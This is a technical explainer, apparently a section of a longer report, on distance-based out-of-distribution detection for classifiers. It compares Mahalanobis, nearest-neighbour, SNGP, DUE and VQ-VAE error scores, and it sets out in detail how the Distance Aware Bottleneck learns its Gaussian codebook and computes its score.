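A covariance matrix for 512 features has over 130,000 distinct entries to estimate. If each class has its own matrix, a class with fewer training images than features will have one that can't be inverted without some correction. A single shared matrix is estimated from the pooled data of all classes.

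DDU measures ambiguity separately, using softmax entropy, and only for inputs whose density is high. Mukhoti and colleagues show that one mixture of Gaussians generally can't be both the best density estimate and the best-calibrated classifier, which is a reason to use separate measures. They also trained on growing subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset that includes ambiguous digits. With more training data, the digits' feature density rose and their softmax entropy stayed about the same, which is how measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively, should behave on familiar inputs.

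### All the training examples

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues avoids any assumption about the shape of the data by storing the features of every training image. It works as follows:

1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length, so that all the vectors have length 1, and store the results.
2. Do the same to the features of the new input.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to the stored vectors and sort the distances.
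4. Use the *k*-th smallest as the score.

Dividing a feature vector by its length means that only its direction affects the distance. Sun and colleagues found this step important, and report that the plain nearest-neighbour distance in a standard classifier's features doesn't perform well.

The *k*-th distance is closely related to the density of training points near the input. Suppose the data are two-dimensional, and the 50th neighbour is 0.2 away from one input and 0.4 away from another. The circle around the second input has four times the area but contains the same number of training points, so the density there is about a quarter as high. A larger *k* also makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images. If a single picture of an aeroplane were in the cat-dog data, it could make every similar aeroplane look familiar with *k* = 1 but not with *k* = 50. Sun and colleagues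 used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, the FPR@95 was 58% for MSP, 38% for the Mahalanobis score and 29% for nearest neighbours, all with the same network. Results varied widely between datasets, and neither of the last two methods was better than the other on all of them. The Mahalanobis score missed only 9% of the house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but it missed 84% of the photographs of places, compared with 48%.

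The choice of encoder also affects the result, and can matter more than the choice of distance. Sun and colleagues trained another network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. The average FPR@95 fell to 11% for nearest neighbours and 17% for a Mahalanobis score on the same features. On ImageNet, also with contrastive training, the FPR@95 was about 25 points lower for nearest neighbours than for the Mahalanobis score.

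Storage is the obvious drawback, though Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds. The score needs no labels, so it can use an encoder trained without them.

The threshold can also come from the stored data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the *k*-th distance for every stored example and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, exceed it. This is convenient, but the encoder may fit its training images more tightly than new familiar ones. If so, more than 5% of new familiar inputs would cause an alarm, and it would be safer to set the threshold with familiar images kept out of training.

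### Representative points

Between one centre per class and all 50,000 images, there is the option of learning a small set of points that stands for the rest. Gaussian processes offer a way to do this. A Gaussian process predicts a value at a new point from its similarity to stored points, and it returns a variance along with the prediction. A common measure of similarity is

*k*(*h*, *h*′) = exp(−‖*h* − *h*′‖² / 2)

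With one stored point and no noise, the variance is 1 − *k*². It is 0 at the stored point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and above 0.999 at a distance of 3. With many stored points, the variance is small near any of them and approaches 1 far from all of them.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for wanting this behaviour. When nothing is known about labels outside the training domain, the best worst-case prediction is the classifier's own, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar, with the remaining probability divided equally among the classes. If the cat-dog classifier gives dog a 95% probability but the input has only a 10% chance of being familiar, the probability of dog becomes 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55%. This weighting requires estimating how far the input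 is from the training data.

An exact Gaussian process on 50,000 images needs a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of images. Liu and colleagues' method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), replaces the final layer with an approximation that stores no points at all. It passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine waves, giving a vector *Φ*(*h*) of length *D*, chosen so that the product of two such vectors approximates their similarity *k*. The classifier is then a linear layer on *Φ*, and the record of the training data is one *D* × *D* matrix per class:

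*P* = *I* + Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) *Φ*ᵢ*Φ*ᵢᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of the class for training image *i*. The variance for a new input, *Φ*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*Φ*, is low when the training images often produced similar values of *Φ*. The longer paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), stresses that the aim was a simple baseline, not a close match to an exact Gaussian process.

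Because the shortcut uses cosine waves, which don't fade with distance, each training image's contribution to *P* also lowers the variance far from that image. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on a thousand points, but when trained on a million it was as certain there as where it had data. The Bayesian last layer in the previous section has the same weakness.

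Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) learns representative points, called inducing points. K-means clustering first places them at the centres of groups of training features. Training then adjusts the points and the encoder together so that a Gaussian process defined on the points approximates one defined on all the data. On CIFAR-10, ten inducing points were enough, and adding more made no significant difference. Training took only about 3% longer than for an ordinary softmax network. In the one-dimensional test, DUE trained on a million points stayed uncertain in the gap in the data.

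Two papers compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, both with a type of network called a Wide-ResNet. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | DDU paper | DUE paper |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | not tested | 0.958 |
| DDU | 0.979 | not tested |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.967 |

In this comparison, DUQ and SNGP, which use special output layers, did about as well as plain softmax entropy. DDU, which fits Gaussians after training, did better and matched an ensemble with a fraction of the computation. Results were weaker on ImageNet-O, a harder test made up of photographs of unfamiliar objects chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50 network, DDU had an AUROC of 0.59 and softmax entropy 0.51.

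DUQ, DDU, SNGP and DUE are deterministic uncertainty methods, which compute the score in one pass through one network. All four also constrain the encoder to limit feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a warning that the reliability of deterministic uncertainty scores depends on the network's architecture and training.

### Codes learned for compression

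The word "codebook" comes from vector quantization, a way of compressing data. In a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), an encoder turns an input into a set of vectors. The method replaces each vector *z* with the nearest code *e* in the codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the codes. *VP-VAE* (Zhai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) turns an image of 256 × 256 pixels into a grid of 32 × 32 vectors. With 16,384 codes, recording which code replaced each vector takes 14 bits per vector, so the image takes about 1.8 kilobytes instead of 197.

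Lai, Zou and Lerman (2022), in *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder*, set out the standard training loss, which is, in simplified form:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*e* − *z*‖² + *β*‖*z* − *e*‖²

The first term makes the reconstruction *x̂* resemble the input *x*. The other two look alike, but one moves the code towards the encoding and the other moves the encoding towards the code. The constant *β* sets how strongly the encoder adapts. No term involves a class label, so the model can be trained on unlabelled data.

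Two errors from a trained VQ-VAE can signal that an input is unfamiliar. Quantization error is the average squared distance between an input's encodings and the codes that replace them. For example, if the codes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), an encoding at (1, 0) has a squared distance of 1 from its code and an encoding at (3, 3) has a squared distance of 10, so an input with these two encodings has a quantization error of 5.5. Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the input and the decoder's output.

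Quantization error can be low when reconstruction error is high, and vice versa. If the encoder maps an image of an aeroplane exactly onto codes learned from dogs, the quantization error is zero, but the reconstruction error is large because the decoder can only produce something like a dog. An encoding may also lie some way from its code while the decoder still produces a passable copy.

Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, compared both signals on arc welding. Their classifier used recordings of current and voltage to predict whether a weld was satisfactory. They trained it on 48,758 welding cycles from overlap joints, where one metal sheet lies on another, and tested it on 104,531 cycles from T-joints. The classifier combined a VQ-VAE with a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, which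 also learned to predict each code from the codes before it. This gave a third signal, the sequence loss, which is the average negative log probability of the codes that actually occurred. Unlike quantization error, the sequence loss can register a rare sequence of codes that are each common.

| Signal | Mean OOD-Score over five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence loss | 0.35 | 0.08 |
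| MSP | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Quantization error | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The OOD-Score is Hahn and colleagues' own measure and is not comparable to an AUROC. It equals 1 − F_T / (1.5 × F_O), where F_T and F_O are F1 scores, a measure of classification performance, on unfamiliar T-joints and familiar overlap joints. Equal performance on both gives 0.33. The best result, 0.35, is only just above that, and the 0.20 for quantization error, taken at face value, means that F1 was higher on the T-joints. Hahn and colleagues also set the thresholds to separate the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes on overlap joints, which tests misclassification prediction. The study gives some reason to prefer the sequence loss to quantization error for this kind of data, but little evidence of how well either detects unfamiliar inputs.

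The sequence loss was still useful for deciding when to retrain. In a simulated production run with 53 batches of welds, Hahn and colleagues retrained the classifier only when the alarm went off, which happened 17 times. It performed about as well as with retraining after every batch. Labeling a weld requires cutting it open, so needing fewer labels saves money.

### Unfamiliar images that reconstruct well

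Hahn and colleagues suggest that the error signals were weak because the VQ-VAE reconstructed T-joint recordings well even though the classifier performed poorly on them. Two compression studies found something similar for images.

Zhai and colleagues trained their method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested it on both COCO and ImageNet. With 16,384 codes, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as pixel error falls, was 25.20 decibels on COCO and 25.43 on ImageNet. Squared error was therefore about 5% lower on ImageNet, the unfamiliar collection, but two measures closer to human perception were slightly worse there. The shift between the collections is mild because both show everyday scenes and objects.

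*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. A standard VQ-VAE trained on ImageNet had a lower reconstruction loss on FFHQ, a collection of face portraits, than on ImageNet itself (0.0138 against 0.0294). Portraits with smooth skin and blurred backgrounds are probably easier to compress than the varied scenes in ImageNet. A threshold on this loss would tend to accept the faces and reject familiar but cluttered photographs.

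Speech showed the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues' codebook, trained on recorded audiobooks, scored 2.58 for audio quality on new audiobook recordings and 2.18 on Common Voice, a set of recordings by volunteers. All these figures are averages over datasets, so they can't be used to calculate an AUROC. But they show that a small reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean an input is familiar. Zhai and colleagues present good reconstruction of new data as a strength, which it is for compression. But the more widely useful a codebook's small visual parts are, as edges and patches of colour are, the less its reconstruction error reveals about where an image came from.

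### Unused codes

In ordinary training, a code moves only when it is the nearest code to some encoding. A code that starts far from the data may therefore never move, while frequently chosen codes keep improving. This is called codebook collapse. Fang and colleagues found that a standard VQ-VAE used only 2.5% of its 16,384 codes on ImageNet, or about 410. They raised usage to 100% by adding a loss term that pulls the overall distribution of the codes towards that of the encodings.

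The share of codes in use can still be misleading. If one of four codes handles 97% of the encodings and the others handle 1% each, usage is 100% despite the imbalance. Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of code use, reflects how evenly the codes are used. It would be 4 if all four were used equally, and here it is about 1.2.

Collapse can harm a distance score because, if a few codes have to cover all the familiar data, many familiar encodings lie far from any code and their scores overlap with those of unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues simulated collapse with encodings scattered over one disc and codes over another. Code usage was only 2% and the quantization error was 1.19 when the discs were far apart, compared with 100% and 0.05 when they coincided.

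Unused codes can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Suppose all familiar encodings lie between 0 and 1 on a line, with one code at 0.5 and an unused code at 5. An unfamiliar input encoded at 5.1 is then 0.1 from a code, though it is at least 4.1 from every familiar encoding. Before computing distances, an engineer can prevent this by deleting every code that no training example uses.

A codebook can also pick up contamination from its training data. Lai and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on a set of faces, 5% of them masked, and it generated more masked faces than bare ones. Codes that represent such contamination would make similar inputs look familiar later. Each network also needs its own threshold, because quantization errors aren't comparable across networks: doubling the scale of all encodings and codes quadruples the error.

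### The methods side by side

The last column of the table concerns networks already trained as ordinary classifiers. Codes can be added to such a network by clustering its features, much as Zhai and colleagues build their codebook only after training the encoder. The Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB) also uses a codebook, but its codes are probability distributions instead of points.

| Method | What is stored | Distance or score | Labels needed? | Fits a pre-trained network? |
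|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class centres and one covariance matrix | Distance to nearest centre, in units of spread | Yes | Yes |
| DUQ | One learned centre per class | One minus the largest radial basis function | Yes | No |
| DDU | A centre and covariance matrix per class | Negative log density | Yes | Partly: the density does, but the encoder's constraint applies during training |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of all training examples | Distance to the *k*-th nearest | No | Yes |
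| SNGP | A matrix over random features | Gaussian-process variance | Yes | No |
| DUE | A few learned points | Gaussian-process variance | Yes | No |
| Quantization error | A codebook | Squared distance to the nearest code | No | Yes, with codes from clustering |
| Reconstruction error | A codebook and a decoder | Squared difference between input and copy | No | Only after training a decoder |

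## How does the Distance Aware Bottleneck learn and use its codebook?

The codes in a VQ-VAE are points, trained so that a decoder can rebuild the input. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) presents the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), whose codes are Gaussian distributions and whose decoder predicts the label instead. The encoder also turns each input into a Gaussian, and the score is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that Gaussian and the codes. DAB combines two older ideas, the information bottleneck and rate-distortion theory.

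### Keeping only what predicts the label

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue in *The information bottleneck method* that a good summary depends on what it is for. For example, a transcript of a speech contains far less information than the recording but preserves every word. It leaves out the speaker's accent, which is fine unless someone wants to identify the speaker. Their method therefore uses a second variable to determine which parts of the signal matter. This variable could be the transcript for a speech recording, and it is the label for a classifier.

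The method measures information with mutual information. *I*(*A*;*B*) is the average amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*, and it is zero if the two are independent. With an input *X*, a label *Y* and an encoding *Z* of the input, the information bottleneck looks for the encoding that maximises

*I*(*Z*;*Y*) − *β* *I*(*Z*;*X*)

The first term rewards an encoding for information about the label, and the second penalises it for information about the input. If half of all photographs show cats and half show dogs, the label contains one bit. A perfect encoding could then discard everything about a photograph except that bit. A larger *β* means stronger compression. (Tishby and colleagues attach the constant to the other term, so in their paper a larger *β* means weaker compression.)

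Neither term is easy to compute for a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a network can optimise. Their encoder outputs a mean and a covariance for each input, which define a Gaussian *p*(*z*|*x*). A decoder *q*(*y*|*z*) predicts the label from a random sample *z* of that Gaussian. The better the decoder predicts, the more information about the label *Z* must contain, which gives a lower bound on *I*(*Z*;*Y*). For the other term they chose a reference distribution *r*(*z*), because the average KL divergence from the encodings to any such reference is at least *I*(*Z*;*X*). Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), minimises

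average of [ −ln *q*(*y*|*z*) + *β* KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*)) ]

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second pulls every encoding towards the reference, which Alemi and colleagues fixed as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The network draws standard Gaussian noise *ε* and computes *z* as the mean plus *ε* times the standard deviation. The noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent works despite the random sampling.

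On MNIST's handwritten digits, VIB with *β* = 0.001 had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose steeply once *β* passed about 0.01, where the encodings contained less than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about each image, too little to tell ten digits apart. With very small *β*, the variance of the encodings shrank almost to zero, and the network behaved as if it encoded each image as a single point.

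### Why the reference is a centroid

VIB's second term is already a distance between an input's encoding and a fixed object. To use it as a measure of unfamiliarity, the reference should represent the training data, and the formula for the average divergence shows which reference does this best:

average KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + KL(*p*(*z*) ‖ *r*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the average of the encodings of all the training inputs. The first term on the right doesn't depend on *r*, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*(*z*). The average therefore has the smallest mean divergence from the encodings. This makes it their centroid, just as the average of a set of points has the smallest mean squared distance from those points. Tishby and colleagues use this fact to prove that their algorithm converges.

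KL divergence resembles squared Euclidean distance in this way because both are Bregman divergences, a large family of distance measures that also includes squared Mahalanobis distance. *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) proves that the average is the unique centroid for this family, meaning the point with the smallest mean divergence from the data. If *μ* is the average and *s* is any other candidate, choosing *s* raises the mean divergence by exactly the divergence from *μ* to *s*, which is positive.

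The exact average is inconvenient, though. For 50,000 training images it is a mixture of 50,000 Gaussians, and the KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no simple formula. A single Gaussian is much easier to handle. Davis and Dhillon, in *Differential Entropic Clustering of Multivariate Gaussians*, split the divergence between two Gaussians into a part for spread and a part for position. In one dimension, for an encoding with mean *m* and variance *v* and a reference with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², it is

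½ (*v*/*σ*² − ln(*v*/*σ*²) − 1) + (*m* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

The first part is zero when the variances are equal. The second is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. In more dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances.

Davis and Dhillon also found the best single Gaussian for a group of Gaussians with means *m*ᵢ, covariances *S*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ that add up to one:

*μ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *m*ᵢ

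*S* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*S*ᵢ + (*m*ᵢ − *μ*)(*m*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ)

The mean of a group's centroid is the average of its members' means. The centroid's covariance is the average of the members' covariances plus a term for how far their means lie from the centroid's mean, so the centroid of a scattered group is broader than its members.

If a training set has two encodings, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), where the first number is the mean and the second the variance, the single Gaussian that best fits both is N(0, 5). Each training encoding has a divergence of 0.80 from this Gaussian, but a new encoding N(0, 1), which lies in the gap between them, has a divergence of 0.40. Measured against the single Gaussian, the new encoding therefore looks more familiar than the training data.

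One remedy is a more flexible reference. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, used a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians in three dimensions and estimated the divergence from it by sampling. They trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and used this divergence, called the rate, to detect unfamiliar images. The rate detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.832 for the entropy of the same network's predictions. The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, computed after dividing its logits by 100, did worse than the rate on digits, at 0.889, but better on random noise and on clothing turned upside down.

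The rate also differed from the network's confidence in ways that made sense. A picture of a handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, though the network was very confident that it was a handbag. Other pictures had a low rate, but the network split its probability evenly between two classes. DAB also keeps the score separate from the class probabilities, but replaces the single reference with a codebook.

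### Compression with a fixed number of codes

Rate-distortion theory studies how well a limited description can represent the output of a source. On a poster about DAB, Apostolopoulou and colleagues describe the training dataset as a source that generates examples. A codebook describes each example by the identity of a code. The rate is how much information this identity gives about the example, and the distortion is the average distance between examples and their codes. More codes allow lower distortion but usually require a higher rate.

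DAB measures distortion as the KL divergence from an input's encoding to a code. It allows soft assignments, so an encoding can belong 70% to one code and 30% to another. Let *π*ₓ(*c*) be the share of input *x* assigned to code *c*, *π*(*c*) the average share over all inputs, and *q*_c the Gaussian that serves as code *c*. With a fixed number *k* of codes, the problem is to choose the codes and assignments that minimise

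*I*(*X*;*C*) + *α* × average of Σ_c *π*ₓ(*c*) KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *q*_c)

where *I*(*X*;*C*) is the rate and *α* sets the importance of the distortion.

The two encodings above show the trade-off. If each has its own code, the distortion is almost zero and the rate is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With the single code N(0, 5), the rate is zero and the distortion is 0.80. At *α* = 1, the total is 0.69 for two codes and 0.80 for one, so two codes are better. At *α* = 0.5, the distortion counts half as much, so the single code is better because its total falls to 0.40 while the total for two codes stays at about 0.69.

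Fixing *k* makes the problem harder in one respect. The classical Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best assignments when the codes are already known, but if the codes can move too, there may be several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Banerjee and colleagues show that alternately updating the codes and the assignments leads to one of these optima, which need not be the best overall. They also prove that this problem is equivalent to fitting a mixture of *k* distributions to the data by maximum likelihood. A codebook is therefore closely related to the density models of the previous section, although DAB doesn't use its codes as a plain mixture density.

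Tishby and colleagues criticise rate-distortion theory because someone has to choose the distance first, and that choice determines which features of the data the compression keeps. DAB uses a fixed formula for the distance, but addresses this problem by training the encoder with labels, so the encodings it compares are learned. Two photographs that differ only in the background can get nearly the same encoding if the background doesn't help to predict the label.

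### The loss, term by term

DAB minimises the classification loss and the compression cost together. Up to a rescaling of the constants, its loss is

*L* = average of [ −ln *q*(*y*|*z*) ] + *β* × average of [ Σ_c *π*ₓ(*c*) KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *q*_c) ] + (*β*/*α*) × *I*(*X*;*C*)

The first term is the classification loss from VIB. It rises when the decoder gives the correct label a low probability, so minimizing it pushes the encodings of cats and dogs apart.

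The distance term has the same role as VIB's divergence from a single reference. It pulls each encoding and the codes it mostly belongs to towards each other. Training a VQ-VAE also does this, but DAB measures the distance between whole distributions, so an encoding can reduce it by changing its spread as well as its position. Because DAB uses several codes instead of a single reference, the encodings of cats and dogs can be far from each other and still have small distances to the codebook.

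The last term is the rate, written out as

*I*(*X*;*C*) = average of Σ_c *π*ₓ(*c*) ln( *π*ₓ(*c*) / *π*(*c*) )

The term is zero if every input has the same assignment shares, and reaches ln *k* if each input belongs to exactly one code and all *k* codes are used equally. It penalises sharp assignments, so an encoding halfway between two equally common codes belongs equally to both.

No term in the training objective assigns a label to a code, and the number of codes, *k*, can differ from the number of classes. The labels still affect the codes through the encoder. Apostolopoulou and colleagues' poster shows how many CIFAR-10 test images belonged to each code during training, and the images belonging to each code increasingly came from the same class.

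### Four alternating updates

The loss depends on the networks, the assignments, the average shares and the codes. Apostolopoulou and colleagues update these four in turn, holding the others fixed:

1. **Encoder and decoder.** A gradient step changes the weights of both networks to reduce the classification loss plus *β* times the distance term. The rate doesn't matter here because the assignments are fixed.
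2. **Assignments.** Each input's shares become *π*ₓ(*c*) = *π*(*c*) exp(−*α* KL_c) / Σ_j *π*(*j*) exp(−*α* KL_j), where KL_c is the divergence from the input's encoding to code *c*.
3. **Average shares.** Each *π*(*c*) becomes the average of *π*ₓ(*c*) over the training inputs.
4. **Codes.** Each code moves towards the centroid of the encodings, weighted by how much of each belongs to that code.

The assignment formula has the same form as softmax, with −*α* times the distance in place of a logit. Nearby codes get large shares, and among equally distant codes, those used more heavily get larger shares. This exponential form is the exact solution when the codes and average shares are fixed, as Tishby and colleagues show for general rate-distortion problems.

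The third update is another centroid calculation. The rate is the average KL divergence from each input's shares to the reference shares *π*, and it is smallest when *π* is the average of the inputs' shares. For the fourth update, DAB uses Davis and Dhillon's covariance formula for its codes. Their formulas give the best single Gaussian for a weighted group of Gaussians.

A small invented example illustrates the last three updates. Suppose four training encodings have means of −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a variance of 1, and the codes start at N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) with equal average shares and *α* = 1. The encoding at 3 has a distance of 2 from the right-hand code and 8 from the left-hand one, so 99.8% of it belongs to the right-hand code. The encoding at 1 has distances of 0 and 2, so 88% of it belongs to the right-hand code. The average shares stay at one half each because the example is symmetrical.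 Taking the weighted centroid then moves the right-hand code's mean from 1 to 1.87 and raises its variance from 1 to 2.49. The variance rises because the code has to cover the separate means at 1 and 3, along with small contributions from the two left-hand encodings.

These formulas also imply that the codes must start out different. Two codes with the same mean, covariance and average share get equal assignments from every input, so they receive the same updates and stay identical.

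If the encoder is fixed and each of the three codebook updates uses all the training data, none of them can increase the compression objective. Banerjee and colleagues note that the updates can run in any order, though different orders may end in different local optima. In DAB the encoder also changes during training, which moves the encodings, so codes learned early can be far out of date by the end unless the updates continue throughout.

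### The score and a two-code example

A new input needs one pass through the encoder, which gives its Gaussian *p*(*z*|*x*). The assignment formula supplies its shares of the finished codes, and the score is the expected distance:

*s*(*x*) = Σ_c *π*ₓ(*c*) KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *q*_c)

The KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula, so no sampling is necessary. The table gives the calculation for four encodings, using two codes, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), with equal average shares and *α* = 1.

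| Encoding | Distance to N(−2, 1) | Distance to N(2, 1) | Share of N(2, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1.8, 1) | 7.22 | 0.02 | 99.93% | 0.025 |
| N(0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 2.0 |
| N(5, 1) | 24.50 | 4.50 | nearly 100% | 4.5 |
| N(2, 0.01) | 9.81 | 1.81 | 99.97% | 1.81 |

The encoding at 1.8 is close to a code and scores almost zero. The one at 0 lies between the codes and scores 2.0, and the one at 5 lies beyond both and scores 4.5. With an alarm threshold of 1, the detector would accept the first and flag the other two. As with DUQ, a familiar photograph of a cat and a dog together could be encoded between the codes and score as unfamiliar, unless such photographs are common enough in training for a code to move there.

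The fourth encoding is centred exactly on a code, so the position part of its nearest distance is zero. Its variance is one hundredth of the code's, so the spread part is ½ (0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 1.81. This encoding scores nearly as high as the one in the gap, but a threshold on the distance between means alone would accept it.

A precise encoding can still count as unfamiliar. Its variance measures how much noise the encoder adds to its output for that input, and the codes record how much noise it usually adds for familiar inputs. A departure in either direction increases the score, but a variance that is too large increases it more than one that is too small by the same factor. An encoding N(2, 100), with a variance a hundred times too large, scores about 47, while a variance a hundred times too small adds about 1.8 in one dimension. When dimensions vary independently, their contributions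 from spread add up, so a variance a hundred times too small in each of eight dimensions would add about 14.5.

The codebook can be very small. Ten codes in eight dimensions, for example, would take 450 numbers: 80 for the means, 360 for the distinct entries of the covariance matrices and 10 for the average shares. The nearest-neighbour method takes 25.6 million on CIFAR-10. The inverse of each covariance matrix can also be computed in advance, because it doesn't depend on the new input.

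### From one code to one per training example

With *k* = 1, every input belongs to the same code, so the rate is zero and the loss becomes the VIB loss with a learned Gaussian as the reference. The score is then the divergence from that Gaussian. The next table compares four possible references for the same two training encodings, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1).

| Reference | Training encoding N(2, 1) | New encoding N(0, 1) | New encoding N(5, 1) |
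|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed N(0, 1), as in the original VIB | 2.0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| One code, N(0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| Equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DAB with two codes and *α* = 1 | 0.003 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Both single Gaussians wrongly rank the encoding in the gap as more familiar than the training data. An actual VIB network would adapt its encoder to the reference, which might reduce this error but would move the classes closer together. The mixture and the DAB codebook both correctly rank the training data as more familiar.

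The mixture resembles the reference that Alemi, Fischer and Dillon used, and it treats rare inputs differently from a codebook. Suppose 99% of the training encodings are N(−2, 1) and 1% are N(2, 1). With matching weights, a rare encoding's divergence from the mixture is about 4.1, but its DAB score is only 0.26 because the score measures distance to the codes and omits the penalty for using a rare one. This helps if an alarm should accept rare but familiar inputs, such as hairless cats, but not if the rare training examples are contamination.

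The average shares give some protection against unused codes, since a code with an average share of exactly zero has no effect on the score. A tiny positive share is less safe because the exponential can outweigh it. Suppose an input lies right on a code with a share of one in a million, and all the other codes are at a distance of 20. With *α* = 1, over 99% of the input belongs to the almost unused code, so it is still sensible to delete such codes after training.

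At the other extreme, *k* can equal the number *N* of training examples, so each code can copy the encoding of one example. With sharp assignments, every training example's distance then falls to zero, so nothing is compressed and the distance term no longer constrains the encoder. A new input's score becomes its distance to the nearest stored encoding, much like a nearest-neighbour score. This outcome isn't guaranteed if *α* is small, because merging some codes may lower the rate by more than it increases the distortion.

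A useful codebook has a moderate number of codes. With too few, one broad Gaussian has to cover several groups and the gaps between them. More codes can follow the training data more closely, but they require more storage and leave less data for estimating each code's covariance.

### What α and β control

The constant *α* determines how sharply DAB assigns inputs to codes. As *α* grows, each input's share in its nearest code approaches 1, and the score approaches the distance to that code. Banerjee and colleagues show that soft clustering becomes ordinary hard clustering in this limit. At *α* = 0, distance has no effect, so every input has the same shares, all the codes have the same centroid, and the codebook behaves like a single code however large *k* is.

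A low *α* can also spoil the scores from a good codebook. If the codes stay at −2 and 2 but *α* drops from 1 to 0.1, the encoding N(1.8, 1) has a 33% share in the distant code, and its score rises from 0.025 to about 2.4. The encoding in the gap between the codes still scores 2.0, so it now looks more familiar than the one close to a code. An engineer who changes *α* after training should therefore check the ranking and set a new threshold.

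The constant *β* sets the weight of compression relative to classification in the loss. If *β* is zero, the codes have no effect on the encoder, and its variance may shrink towards zero as it did in VIB. The encodings can then support accurate classification without forming compact groups that a few codes describe well. If *β* is too large, the encoder can lower its loss by moving all inputs close to the codes regardless of their labels, which reduces accuracy. Classification error alone may not be enough to choose the best *β* for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because *β* affects class predictions and codebook distances differently.

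As with quantization errors, scores from different DAB models aren't comparable, since a higher score may only reflect narrower codes.

### Pre-trained networks and class predictions

DAB can be added to a large network that has already been trained. Apostolopoulou and colleagues also used it with a ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained to classify ImageNet images. For each image, DAB's encoder uses features from the existing layers to compute the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, and training fits the codebook to these Gaussians. This requires training images and labels, but it can avoid repeating most of the original network's training.

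If the pre-trained layers stay fixed, DAB can only compress the information that their features contain. Training those layers too gives DAB more freedom, but takes more computation and may change the behaviour of a network that an engineer has already tested. A new decoder may also predict differently from the original final layer. If the predictions must stay exactly the same, an engineer could keep the original network for classification and use DAB's encoder only for the score.

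After training, the codebook doesn't affect the predicted class, because the decoder computes class probabilities from the encoding without using the distance. If the aeroplane from the cat-dog example has an encoding far from every code, DAB may give it a score of 4.5 and still classify it as a dog with 95% probability. In DUQ, by contrast, the class outputs are functions of distance, and Liu and colleagues argue for moving the probabilities towards an even split when an input is probably unfamiliar.

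Because the prediction and the score are separate outputs, an engineer can distinguish a familiar but ambiguous input, which gets an evenly split prediction and a low score, from an unfamiliar input that gets a confident prediction and a high score. But the score affects the system's behavior only if another component compares it with a threshold and acts on the result.

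## How well did the codebook distance do in its own tests?

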